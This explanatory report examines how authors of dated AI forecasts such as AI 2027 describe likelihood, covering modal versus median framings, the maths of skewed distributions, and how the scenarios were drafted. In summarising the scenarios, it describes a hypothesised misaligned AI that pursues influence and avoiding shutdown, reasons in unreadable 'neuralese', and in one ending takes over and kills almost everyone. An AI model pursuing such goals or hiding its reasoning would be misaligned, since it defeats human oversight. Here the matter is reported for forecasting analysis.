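# How authors of dated AI scenarios describe their likelihood: modal, median and illustrative framings

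## Dated stories about AI and the ways authors state their likelihood

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly come as trend lines, survey answers or probabilities, but some forecasters write dated narratives instead. A dated narrative is a story about future AI development that places events in particular months or years. For example, a company might finish training a model in March and a government might react in May. Some forecasters call their story the most likely path, or say that they set it at a median date. Others offer it as an illustration, as one branch of several, or as a plan that they would like governments to follow. These descriptions imply very different odds, but they are easy to confuse.

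The best-known dated narrative is *AI 2027*, published on April 3, 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the nonprofit after leaving his job as a governance researcher at OpenAI in 2024, wrote the content of the story with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in livelier prose. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its own AI models to speed up AI research. China steals one of those models in February 2027. In March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the best human coder's work in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Each advance in AI then speeds up the research further, and by December 2027 the company has superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Along the way, OpenBrain's staff find signs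 that their newest model is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the model, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and humans stay in control.

Kokotajlo had published an earlier dated scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It covered the years 2022 to 2026. He had meant to continue to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) but "chickened out". He wrote this in an introduction to the sequel, *AI 2027*, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The sequel took more than a year. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August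 2026), an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland told Filan that he wrote most of a first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, and that Larsen joined about six months later. Lifland said that Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level plot, while Dean, working part-time, handled the forecasts of computing power and security.

### Modes, medians and percentiles

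A story can put a milestone (a defined level of AI capability, such as the superhuman coder) in only one month. The forecaster who writes it will usually think that many different dates are possible and give each some chance. The full set of those chances is a probability distribution, and people in this field call a forecaster's distribution over a milestone's arrival date their "timelines". Here is an invented example, for a forecaster who is asked at the end of 2026 when AGI will arrive:

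| Arrival of AGI | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 17% | 37% |
| 2029 | 11% | 48% |
| 2030 | 8% | 56% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 24% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

The modal year is the single year with the highest chance of AGI arriving, here 2027. The row for 2031 to 2040 has a larger number, but it covers ten years and averages 2.4% a year. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. Here it falls in 2030, because the running total is 48% at the end of 2029 and passes 50% the following year.

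The median is the 50th percentile, and other percentiles apply the same idea to other shares of the probability. In this example, the 20th percentile is the end of 2027 and the 80th is the end of 2040.

So a story that puts AGI in 2027 uses the most likely year but still has an 80% chance of being too early. Moving the date to 2030 lowers the chance of naming the right year from 20% to 8%, but it roughly balances the errors, with a 48% chance that AGI comes before 2030 and a 44% chance that it comes after 2030 or never. The choice between the mode (2027) and the median (2030) therefore depends on whether the author cares more about naming the exact year or about not leaning early or late.

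The modal and median years for AGI's arrival differ because the distribution is skewed. AGI cannot arrive before the forecast begins, but it could arrive decades later or never. Those late possibilities move the median later without making any particular late year likely. If the distribution were symmetric with a single peak, the mode and the median would coincide, and there would be much less argument over dated narratives.

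Forecasters also count percentiles from either end, which can cause confusion. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the April 2025 launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like". He was ranking outcomes by speed, so such a scenario is faster than about 80% of the possibilities. Ranked by date from earliest to latest, the same scenario is near the 20th percentile, like the 2027 story in the invented example.

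### Six descriptions

Authors can describe a scenario as modal or median, or in other ways, some of which imply nothing about its probability.

| Description | What the author claims | What the author does not claim |
|---|---|---|
| Modal narrative | No other story told at the same level of detail is more likely | That the story is likely, or that its dates are as likely to be late as early |
| Story set at the median date | The milestone is as likely to arrive before the story's date as after it | That this is the likeliest single year, or that the plot is likely |
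| Story set at an early percentile | There is a stated chance, say 20%, that things move at least this fast | That the author expects things to move this fast |
| Illustrative narrative | Things could go this way | That this way is likelier than any other |
| One branch of several | Events could continue this way from a starting point that the branches share | That this branch is the likeliest (unless the author adds so), or that the branches cover every possibility |
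| Recommendation scenario | People should try to bring these events about | That the events will happen |

"Level of detail", in the first row, means how finely the author divides up the possible outcomes before asking which is most likely. A story called "most likely" is being compared only with others at the same level of detail. A one-line story ("AI automates AI research before 2030") will nearly always be more probable than a month-by-month one.

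A story can fit more than one row. *AI 2027* describes its racing branch as based on what seemed most plausible to its authors, and its slowdown branch as the most likely route from the same fork to an outcome in which humans keep control. Both branches are best guesses in a sense, but the second assumes that things turn out well, so it could be quite improbable overall.

These authors take particular care to separate predicting from recommending, since a confident prediction can encourage what it predicts. In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues write that some people blend the two in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. They deny doing so themselves and say they hope their story does not come true. The AI Futures Project's next big scenario after *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* (2026), is labelled "a recommendation, not a prediction", though its authors add that they think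 the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

### The date, the turning points and the details

Any of these descriptions can apply to a whole story or only to part of it, such as the date of the central milestone, the main turning points on which the rest of the plot depends, or the small details the author had to fill in. An author can claim that one of these parts is likely while thinking that another is not.

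In *AI 2027*, China steals a leading American model in February 2027, which is a turning point in the story. The AI Futures Project also sketches the operation, in which roughly 25 servers each leak about 4% of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) in chunks of around 100 gigabytes, all in under two hours. Someone could think it very likely that China would steal such a model, have little idea of the month, and give that exact method almost no chance.

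Filan asked Lifland which parts of the story the team had thought likely. Lifland said that for the most important high-level matters, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned and how involved the government would get, the team tried to write what they thought most likely. They also meant the timing to be likely, though he allowed that one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode. He called the specific details unlikely and gave the AI's goals as an example. The team made themselves pick one hypothesis about what a misaligned AI would want, and Lifland recalled giving it perhaps 10% or 20%. That is low for a hypothesis that drives so much of the plot, but with many possible goals, even the most likely one may not get a much higher probability.

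AI 2027 also uses different terms for the likelihood of different parts of its story. The introduction calls the scenario as a whole a "best guess". On arrival dates, Kokotajlo and colleagues write in the first footnote that the story shows something like their mode, and that their median for AGI is somewhat later. A later passage covers the pace of progress during 2027, when the AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The AI Futures Project calls this pace roughly its median guess, but says progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster, which would stretch that year to five years or shorten it to about ten weeks.

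The story can consistently combine a modal date for when the process starts with a median estimate of how long it takes. Because the start date is early, the story's date for superintelligence is early too.

The authors also say they become less confident as the story goes on. They consider the part up to the end of 2026 substantially better grounded than what follows, because it rests largely on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page identifies April 2027 as the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, the authors expect governments to start considering extreme moves. By October 2027 they are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most domains, which they compare to predicting the chess moves of a far stronger player. The late turning points are therefore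 much weaker claims than the early ones, though the prose is equally definite about both.

Kokotajlo's 2021 story shows that a scenario can predict a turning point correctly but get its date wrong. He had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, and Astral Codex Ten notes that the restrictions came in late 2022, more than a year earlier. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, but by Alexander's account this turning point failed to materialise. Someone who scored only dates would mark both predictions as misses, which seems unfair to the first. In the introduction that Manuel reposted, Kokotajlo said he hoped *AI 2027* would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. That hope concerns the story's overall shape, and the story could fulfil it even if most of its months were wrong.

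### Why forecasters write stories at all

Lifland saw a reason to include specific details even if most of them are unlikely. He told Filan that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give other people something to accept, reject or build on. He thought that many people had asserted that AI might take over, but few had worked through what this would look like. The team tried to make the story as plausible as possible at their chosen level of detail, which is a weaker aim than making it probable.

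To encourage disagreement, the AI Futures Project offered on its *About Us* page to pay $100 for an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have led the authors to write a substantially different scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It named three existing stories that would have met its standard for an alternative scenario: *AI and Leviathan*, *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* and *A History of The Future*. It also offered to bet against people who disputed its forecasts. One of its stated reasons for writing is that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right.

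Writing a story can also show its authors what they have failed to think about. An abstract argument lets a writer skip steps, for instance by asserting that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find some way to win, but the writer of a month-by-month story has to decide what happens next. Lifland told Filan that when the team reached the question of what their AI wanted, they realised they did not know, so they listed hypotheses, which grew into a separate forecast published alongside the story. The AI Futures Project compares the exercise to the US military gaming out a conflict over Taiwan. The comparison is reasonable, but a war game can be useful even if its scenario is improbable, so this purpose gives an author no particular reason to choose the most likely story, whereas wanting to be graded afterwards does.

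When the writer Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo about the criticism that *AI 2027* is just science fiction, he answered that most fiction exists to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to predict what would happen. His answer describes his intention, but an honest attempt at prediction can still produce an improbable story.

The authors also wanted to reach more readers than a technical forecast would. Lifland told Filan that a scenario feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish it. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander hoped the story would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. But the authors saw a risk that a vivid story would sound more certain than they were. Lifland said this was one reason for the second ending, because the team worried that readers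 would overestimate their confidence in a single ending.

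## How the stories are written, one period at a time

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021 for a workshop on vignettes, which are short, concrete stories about the future. He explained at the top of the page that he wrote a history of 2022, conditioned on it to write a history of 2023, and continued in the same way to 2026. Conditioning on the 2022 history meant assuming it had happened and asking what would come next.

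Each year of the story therefore depends on the years before it. In 2024, AI systems can work through a task by writing notes to themselves, but they go off task and start producing gibberish, so they can't do most tasks reliably. In 2025, developers make a language model one part of a larger system and train the whole system on Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate with and betray each other. In 2026, companies use the same technique to build AI assistants that finally do useful work.

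The middle step was wrong. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that developers had trained their agents on maths, coding and web research problems instead of games. Useful assistants still arrived roughly when predicted. Later steps can still come true after a wrong one, because there may be another way to reach the same result.

Kokotajlo wrote forwards because he thought that most authors pick an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events don't happen in order to prove a point. Writing forwards makes it harder to arrange a story around an ending, though authors with firm views about where AI is heading can still drift towards the outcome they expect, one year at a time.

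He also had trends to follow, such as the falling cost of training, for which he adapted a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In his story, by 2025 better methods have cut the computing needed to train a giant model by a factor of ten since 2020, and the computing itself has become ten times cheaper. A model that would have cost $1 billion to train in 2020 therefore costs $10 million. Where he had no trend to extend, he made things up. He kept asking himself what would really happen, but at many points he kept a passage that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better.

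By 2026 the story's chatbots have hundreds of millions of regular users, so he had to decide what they would say when people asked about their feelings. He told Collier that he thought of this question only when he reached that part of the story.

### What Kokotajlo claimed for the 2021 story

Kokotajlo wanted to make the story as realistic as he could. He meant that he was "not aware of any alternative trajectory that is similarly detailed and clearly more plausible" to him.

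This description is much weaker than calling the story probable. If Kokotajlo had thought of fifty stories this detailed and given each a one-in-a-million chance, all fifty would have fitted it. The description is also slightly weaker than calling the story a modal narrative, which would have to be at least as likely as any other story, including those nobody has thought of. His story only had to avoid being clearly less plausible than the alternatives he knew about.

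Kokotajlo fully expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly. He wanted anyone who later held this against his judgment to produce their own story, written in 2021, that was as detailed as his and more accurate. That is a fair way to compare two people who write such stories, but less fair to a critic who thinks nobody can usefully predict events in this much detail and so had no reason to write one. Kokotajlo told Collier that a fully fleshed-out story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims. He considers stories a complement to ordinary forecasting and encourages people to do both.

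Kokotajlo posted the Effective Altruism Forum copy under the username kokotajlod (2021), with a longer title, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. The title and the statement below it make different claims. A median requires outcomes that can be ordered, as dates can, and there is no obvious way to order whole stories, so the title makes most sense as a claim about the story's pace.

On that reading, the story fits what Kokotajlo believed. In a note added after the release of ChatGPT, he wrote that the median of his AI timelines had been "something like 2029" when he wrote the story. He had also drafted part of the story for 2027, in which AI takes over, and imagined it reaching the singularity (the point at which AI transforms the world explosively fast) between 2027 and 2029.

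The published story therefore stops just before the events that he thought mattered most. He found the takeover difficult and confusing to write about, wanted to get the rest online first, and never finished 2027. He later suspected that many readers who thought AI capable of a takeover was 20 or more years away had found the story about right, without noticing that, in his view, the abilities he gave AI in 2026 would be strong evidence that a takeover was close.

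### How the team drafted AI 2027

Kokotajlo told Collier that the method for AI 2027 was very similar. The AI Futures Project wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the following period, and so on until it reached an ending. Then the team scrapped the draft and did it again. Kokotajlo has described the team's first scenario, which it mostly threw away, as a practice scenario. But Lifland told Filan that many features of the draft from early 2024 remained in the final version.

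Starting again lets authors repair an early period once they see where it leads. But by then they know roughly how the story ends, so they can't write the second draft forwards in quite the same sense. The AI Futures Project says it wrote its first ending, in which the company keeps racing, without aiming for a particular outcome. It chose the outcome of the more hopeful ending in advance, and found that ending harder to write because it had to start from a difficult situation.

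The team also ran tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about how a crisis might unfold. The AI Futures Project describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 players that starts in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Most games end with superintelligence but reach it in very different ways. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others. There are always cyberattacks, Taiwan sometimes faces an invasion, and a few games have escalated to a world war.

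These games help predict what people would do next given what had just happened, which AI 2027 had to do at every step. The players have included researchers from leading AI companies and congressional staffers, who presumably know something about how their institutions would react. But the games begin with the superhuman coder already built and stolen, so they can't show whether or when that would happen. And because the games ended so differently, they give little reason to think that the outcome in AI 2027 was much more likely than the others.

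AI 2027's main page says that about 25 exercises and feedback from over 100 people informed the story. Its *About Us* page mentions more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people, over 30 iterations of the game, and hundreds of people who reviewed the text. These figures may refer to different things, but either way the story received far more outside scrutiny than the 2021 story did. The reviewers who agreed to be named include Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who worries about AI risk, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is near, so being listed as a reviewer does not imply agreement with the story.

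Lifland said that Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others, but rewrote several drafts, including the last one. The AI Futures Project writes that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". So some of the story's vividness comes from his rewriting for style, and readers can't easily tell which of the livelier details anyone had forecast.

All this editing seems to have made the story tamer. When a reader, Thane (2025), wrote that AI 2027 seemed ordinary next to the 2021 story, Kokotajlo agreed that it was more toned down, because it had gone through more scrutiny, space was limited, and its several authors had deleted many subplots and ideas he liked. He guessed that this explained about a third of the difference, and that the rest came from Thane having learned more about AI since 2021. He still considered AI 2027 more speculative in an important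 sense, since the 2021 story mostly extended ordinary AI trends throughout.

The team aimed to be as plausible as possible at their level of detail, but Lifland told Filan that they never worked out in much detail what they were optimising for. They weren't simply choosing the most likely event for each month, since that would produce a story with too few surprises. Filan suggested that they had tried to get the general shape right, including a reasonable number of crazy events. Lifland thought this was about right, though he said that they had probably included too few. Deleting so many subplots probably made this shortage worse.

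### What the research supplements contributed

The AI Futures Project published five research supplements alongside the story. They cover computing power, security, the goals of future AIs, timelines, and takeoff, which here means how quickly AI gets from automating coding to superintelligence. The team worked on the story and the supplements at the same time for months, rather than building the forecasts first and then turning the results into a story. Some supplements shaped the story much more than others.

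The team forecast computing power early, drafting a first version in early 2024, and copied the forecast's figures straight into the story. For example, the story gives China about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project explains this figure in a footnote that counts chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. China has 1.5 million in mid-2025. Over the next year it adds about 450,000 through smuggling, 800,000 through Huawei's production and 250,000 through legal imports, which brings it to 3 million. Lifland said the team could adjust such numbers after writing the story, because small changes barely affect anything else.

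The work on goals had a much larger effect on the plot. According to AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, an AI might end up with the goals in its written instructions, the goals its developers intended, or some distorted version of either. It might also aim to score as highly as possible in training, or pick up other goals that tended to go along with high scores.

For the story, the team chose a hypothesis of this last kind, in which the AI ends up with instrumentally convergent goals. These are goals, such as gaining knowledge and influence or avoiding being shut down, that help with almost any other goal. The AI first pursues them to do its job and then comes to want them for their own sake. The story would have needed a different ending if the team had chosen an AI that wanted what its developers intended.

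The security forecast mattered less and did not lead to large changes. It confirmed the team's view that China would probably steal a model, and it informed some decisions about cyberattacks.

For takeoff, the practice scenario used a simplified version of a model by Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI progress could accelerate. Later work helped the team decide which milestones to include and how much AI would speed up research at each one. One milestone, between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, is an AI that outperforms humans at all the thinking involved in AI research. The racing ending puts it in August 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland can't clearly remember whether the later modelling changed the gaps between the milestones. They kept working on the takeoff model until the last minute and mostly used it to check that the story's pace was reasonable.

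The timelines model was also mostly a check. The team first put AGI in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median at the time. He based it on arguments about what AI would gain from more training on long tasks, together with a very crude version of what became the published model. The finished model and some other evidence moved his median to 2028 before publication, but the team kept the date. Lifland said that moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have taken a lot of work. Each month builds on the one before, so changing an early date means rewriting nearly everything after it, whereas the team can correct a chip count without changing the plot.

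Kokotajlo says the team would have rewritten the story if the model's results had convinced them that 2027 was implausible. So the model could have changed the date, but only if its results had been very different. The AI 2027 website similarly describes the supplement as a justification for thinking it plausible that a superhuman coder arrives by 2027, which is a much weaker claim than that 2027 is the most likely year.

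A mistake in the timelines model doesn't automatically make the story's date wrong, because the date did not come from the finished model. But the model also gives the date less support than it would if the team had started with no year in mind. The team was already writing a story set in 2027 when it chose many of the model's inputs, and its intuitions about AI progress influenced both the story and the inputs. The project did get independent forecasts of timelines and takeoff from an outside group, FutureSearch, which makes the model a somewhat less circular check on the date.

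## Why the most likely story is hard to define

Choosing the most likely next event at each step doesn't necessarily produce the most likely story, even if the author judges every step perfectly. "Mode" has a clear meaning for the year in which one milestone arrives, but a less clear one for a story, which contains many dates as well as turning points that aren't numbers. Figures below without a cited source are this report's own calculations from made-up examples.

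### Likeliest steps do not add up to the likeliest total

Suppose AI has to get through five steps, one after another, to reach superintelligence. The length of each step follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve. This suits durations, which can't be negative but can be very long. The distribution has two parameters, μ (the average of the logarithm) and σ (its spread), and they give three different "central" values:

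- mode = exp(μ − σ²)
- median = exp(μ)
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

Here "exp" is the exponential function, which undoes the logarithm. If each step has a median of 6 months and a σ of 0.8, its mode is 6 × exp(−0.64), or about 3.2 months, and its mean is 6 × exp(0.32), or about 8.3 months. The curve peaks at the mode, but most of the probability lies beyond it, so a step has only a 21% chance of finishing within its modal time.

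An author who gives each step its likeliest length reaches superintelligence after about 16 months. To see how long the five steps are really likely to take, assume that they are independent, so that a delay in one tells us nothing about the others. There is no simple exact formula for a sum of lognormals. The Fenton-Wilkinson approximation replaces the sum with a single lognormal that has the same mean and variance:

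- The means add up to 5 × 8.26, or about 41.3 months.
- The variances add up too, which gives the total a σ² of ln(1 + (exp(0.64) − 1)/5), or about 0.165.
- The median of the total is 41.3 × exp(−0.165/2), or about 38 months.
- The mode of the total is 41.3 × exp(−1.5 × 0.165), or about 32 months.

So the most likely total time is twice the sum of the most likely times for each step. The chance of finishing within 16 months is 1% or 2%.

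A story in which each of five steps takes its most likely time will probably be too short. A step can finish early by at most that time but can run late by years, and with five steps, at least one will probably run very late. Half the time, the longest step alone takes more than about 15 months, which is nearly as long as the whole story.

The assumption of independence matters a lot here, and Lifland doesn't hold it. He told Filan on AXRP that he considers the time until AI automates coding to be quite correlated with the speed of takeoff afterwards. Both depend on how much capability AI developers get from a given amount of computing power and research. If coding automation came within a year, this would suggest that it hadn't needed much of either, and the later milestones might not need much more. Correlation brings the total closer to the sum of the modes:

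| Correlation between the logarithms of the five lengths | Sum of the modes (months) | Mode of the total | Median of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 32 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 23 | 34 |
| Perfect (all five steps equally fast or slow) | 16 | 16 | 30 |

If the steps are perfectly correlated, their modes add up to the mode of the total, though this is still far below the median. The error also shrinks when the steps are less uncertain. With independent steps and a σ of 0.4, the modes sum to about 26 months, and the mode of the total is about 31. To correct for the error, an author would need some view of how uncertain the steps are and how closely they move together.

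People who budget for large projects know this problem. Adding up the most likely cost of each part can give an optimistic total, even if only one part's cost is skewed. In *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimates the cost of 32 drones, each with seven cost elements such as the airframe and the software. The most likely costs sum to $77 million per drone, or $2.47 billion for all 32. GAO then gives each element a range and simulates the programme thousands of times. The median cost is $2.61 billion, with only about a 15% chance of spending $2.47 billion or less. Much of the gap comes from the software, which has a most likely cost of about $35.5 million per drone but could cost as little as $32.3 million or as much as $52.5 million.

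### The likeliest path is untypical

An author could fix the dates and still write a story unlike anything that is likely to happen. Lifland gave Filan the example of a very crazy event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so an author who always writes down the most likely outcome for each month never includes it. But over the 33 months from the publication of AI 2027 in April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%.

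The quiet history is still the most likely single history. The next most likely are the 33 histories in which the event happens in exactly one month. Each has a probability of only about 1.1%, but together they come to slightly more than 37%. So "none" is the most likely answer to "in which months does it happen?", even though "once" is the most likely answer to "how many times does it happen?"

The gap gets much wider with more kinds of event. Suppose there are five independent kinds, such as a war, a crash in AI investment or a major new law, each with a 3% chance a month. Any given month has an 86% chance of passing without any of them, so a story in which all 33 months are quiet is more likely than any other particular story. But that story has less than a 1% chance of happening, and the average history contains about five such events.

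In a forum discussion of AI 2027, one participant made the same point with an image in which each pixel independently has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The most likely image is completely black. At 100 by 100 pixels, it is about 10⁸⁵ times as likely as any particular image with 4,900 white pixels. But there are so many ways to arrange roughly 4,900 white pixels that about 95% of images are between 48% and 50% white, and the all-black image would in practice never appear.

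In information theory, the typical set is a large group of outcomes that all have roughly the same probability. Each is less likely than the single most likely outcome, but together they have nearly all of the probability. When many things are uncertain, the most likely outcome often isn't in the typical set. *Bayesian inference* (2024), a paper on statistical methods, includes a simulation that shows the same effect for continuous measurements, using 100,000 random points, each made up of 30 numbers. The most probable point has every number at zero, but the simulated points all lie far from it because many of their numbers differ modestly from zero, and no single number is large enough to account for the distance. History would probably differ from a modal narrative similarly, through many moderately surprising events, with or without one enormous surprise.

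Choosing the most likely next step each time can also miss the most likely path overall. The same problem arises when a language model, which writes text one word (or part of a word) at a time, always chooses the most probable next word. This method is called greedy search. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of text generation methods, says its main drawback is that it overlooks probable words that can only be reached through a less probable one.

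Choosing the most likely event at each step does not always produce the most likely story. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of leaving AI to private companies and a 40% chance of taking control. If it leaves AI to the companies, four continuations are equally likely, so each two-step story has a probability of 0.6 × 0.25, or 15%. If it takes control, it has a 90% chance of merging the companies into one project, so that story has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. An author who chooses step by step would start with private companies and end up with a 15% story instead of the 36% one.

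Finding the most likely path wouldn't help much, because even that path can be very improbable. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, considers a model whose top word has a 45% chance at every step. The most probable sequence uses the top word every time, but after seven steps its probability is 0.45⁷, or about 0.4%. (The paper gives 0.23%, which is the result for 42%.) A month-by-month story has far more than seven uncertain steps.

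### The answer depends on how outcomes are divided

Months and pixels are already defined, but for most of the choices in a story, the author has to define the options, and how they are defined can determine which one is "most likely".

Lifland's example is the goals of a future AI. If a forecaster lists possible goals very finely, the likeliest entry on the list may be that the AI is very well aligned, because the probability of misalignment is spread over many different misaligned goals. If the forecaster asks only whether the AI is aligned, misalignment may be likelier. Here is an invented set of probabilities that has both properties:

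| What the AI wants | Probability |
|---|---|
| What its developers intended | 30% |
| Misaligned goal A | 15% |
| Misaligned goals B to F | 11% each, 55% in total |
| **Any misaligned goal** | **70%** |

One author could honestly write a story about an aligned AI and call it the most likely outcome. Another could use the same probabilities, honestly call misalignment the most likely outcome, and write a story about goal A. A third could split "what its developers intended" into three different versions with 10% each, and goal A would then be the most likely entry even on the most detailed list.

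Lifland explained that the AI 2027 team first chose whether the AI would be misaligned. They thought misalignment was more likely than alignment in this scenario, so they chose a misaligned AI. They then picked one of the likelier misaligned goals, though Lifland recalls giving it only a 10% or 20% chance. This order seems sensible because whether an AI is misaligned affects the rest of the story more than which misaligned goal it has, but that is a judgment about importance that can't be derived from a probability distribution.

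The team made a similar choice about technical breakthroughs. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AIs gain a shared memory and "neuralese", a way of passing on thoughts as long lists of numbers that humans can't read, shortly before the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland noted that if the team had asked month by month which breakthrough would happen next, the answer might always have been "none". Instead, they assumed that some breakthroughs would come before the superhuman coder and chose the ones they found most likely, even though each might have had less than a 50% chance of arriving so soon. If there were ten independent candidates, each with a 10% chance of arriving by then, the most likely single combination would be no breakthroughs, at 35%, but the chance of at least one would be 65%.

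A critic can therefore doubt a particular breakthrough without doubting that some breakthroughs will happen. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (April 2025), Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence, called neuralese "a point of major uncertainty" because it would need an algorithmic advance to train efficiently. The AI Futures Project could accept this and still defend including neuralese in the scenario.

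Even for dates, the most likely outcome depends on how time is divided. One of the lognormal steps described earlier has a median of 6 months. If time is divided into single months, the most likely is the fourth, with a probability of about 11%. If it is divided into periods that double in length (1 to 2 months, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16 and so on), the most likely is 4 to 8 months, with about 33%. People thinking about the pace of AI progress often use the second kind of scale, as the AI Futures Project did when it wrote that progress in 2027 could be five times slower or faster than in the story. The median is 6 months on either scale, which is one reason to prefer medians for anything that has an order.

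### Running a model at its medians

When a forecast comes from a model with many parameters, setting every parameter to its median and running the model once does not generally give the median forecast. Finding the median requires a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each parameter, runs the model, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle result.

The AI Futures Project reports the two results separately. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland distinguishes the modal year, the median arrival date and the "arrival date with median parameters", and writes that the last can differ significantly from the median of the simulations. (Some newspapers had compared it with the project's older modal year.)

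Whether the single run comes out too early or too late depends on how the model combines its parameters. Using the same lognormal step as before:

| How the steps combine | One run with every step at its median | Median of the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps, one after another | 30 months | about 38 months |
| Two steps side by side, both needed | 6 months | about 9 months |
| Two alternative routes, either is enough | 6 months | about 4 months |

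The simulated median is later than the date from a single run at median values when steps come one after another, because long overruns push it back, or when AI needs two things and has to wait for the slower one. It is earlier when either of two routes would do, because the faster one sets the date. The two dates match exactly in some cases, such as when a model simply multiplies lognormal quantities together. So a reader can't correct for the difference without knowing how the model works.

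A single run of the model makes a good basis for a story because it gives one coherent path, with a date for each milestone. The simulation produces thousands of paths and a median final date, but the runs that end on that date may look very different from each other. An author who wants to present the model's "median scenario" has to choose one of those runs, or use the single run and accept that its final date may not be the median.

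### Harms's objection and the reply

Harms applied this kind of reasoning to AI 2027 in a section of his essay titled "Mode ≠ Median". He understood the team's method as repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step, and he argued that this reproduces the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long projects take. A building project, for example, can take twice as long as planned even when each stage of the plan is reasonable.

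His argument has two parts, one of which is about speed. Harms listed events that could disrupt AI development, including tariffs on AI chips, a major terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, the exposure of an important chief executive as a criminal, and drastic regulation by Congress. Other surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, would speed AI up, but he thought they couldn't do so by as much as the disruptions could slow it down. He therefore placed the loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the modal narrative and around 2030 or 2031 in the median narrative. Forecasts on the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold had the same skew at the time, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

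Harms also called the scenario "unrealistically smooth". He saw no easy fix, because adding a couple of strange and important events would make the story's level of strangeness more realistic but commit it to particular events that probably wouldn't happen. He predicted that people would look back and think the story had been too fast because it left out some unlikely event that happened anyway.

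In Harms's five-step example, the author knows the exact distribution of every step and still gets a total that is far too short. The error involves no bias, so Harms's point goes slightly beyond the planning fallacy as it is usually understood.

The objection applies less well to the speed of AI 2027. The team started from Kokotajlo's median date and wrote the steps to fit, rather than adding up the most likely length of each step. If the year turns out to be too early, the way modes add up won't be the reason. A story can also be much more eventful than AI 2027 and nearly as fast. Harms's own modal timeline had more chaos and only slightly slower progress, with loss of control mostly in 2028. He thought it fairly likely that China would have at least blockaded Taiwan by August 2027.

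On texture Harms seems to be right, and Lifland, who thinks the team probably included too few surprises, more or less agrees.

Lifland gave a fuller reply in the forum discussion of how AI 2027 was holding up. Another participant had understood from Kokotajlo that "mode" meant repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, and objected that with skewed distributions this would produce dates that were systematically too early. Lifland answered that he had used "mode" only for the year in which a superhuman coder was most likely to arrive. He considered the concept not well defined for most other decisions in the story, because the result depends on how one draws the categories and which earlier events one assumes. He said the team had both picked what intuitively felt most likely at each point, mostly without calculating it, and adjusted the result so that the whole looked like a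 plausible trajectory.

This reply deals with the mathematical objection but narrows the claim. If only the arrival year is modal, calling AI 2027 a modal narrative goes too far, and the team hasn't always kept to the narrower meaning. In April 2025 the blogger Randaly (2025), in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, criticised the scenario's forecast that the leading company would have $140 billion of revenue in 2027. Dean replied, apparently describing the whole scenario, that AI 2027 was "not a median forecast but a modal forecast", and so a plausible story for the faster side of what the team expected.

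But Dean's defence of the figure itself was more careful. He asked whether Randaly was assuming the AI capabilities described in the story. Given those capabilities, he thought $140 billion might even be conservative, but he agreed that it wasn't a good median estimate of 2027 revenue if nothing was assumed. Many details in a dated narrative are best read as guesses about what would follow if the main events happened on schedule.

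### Settling the outline before the details

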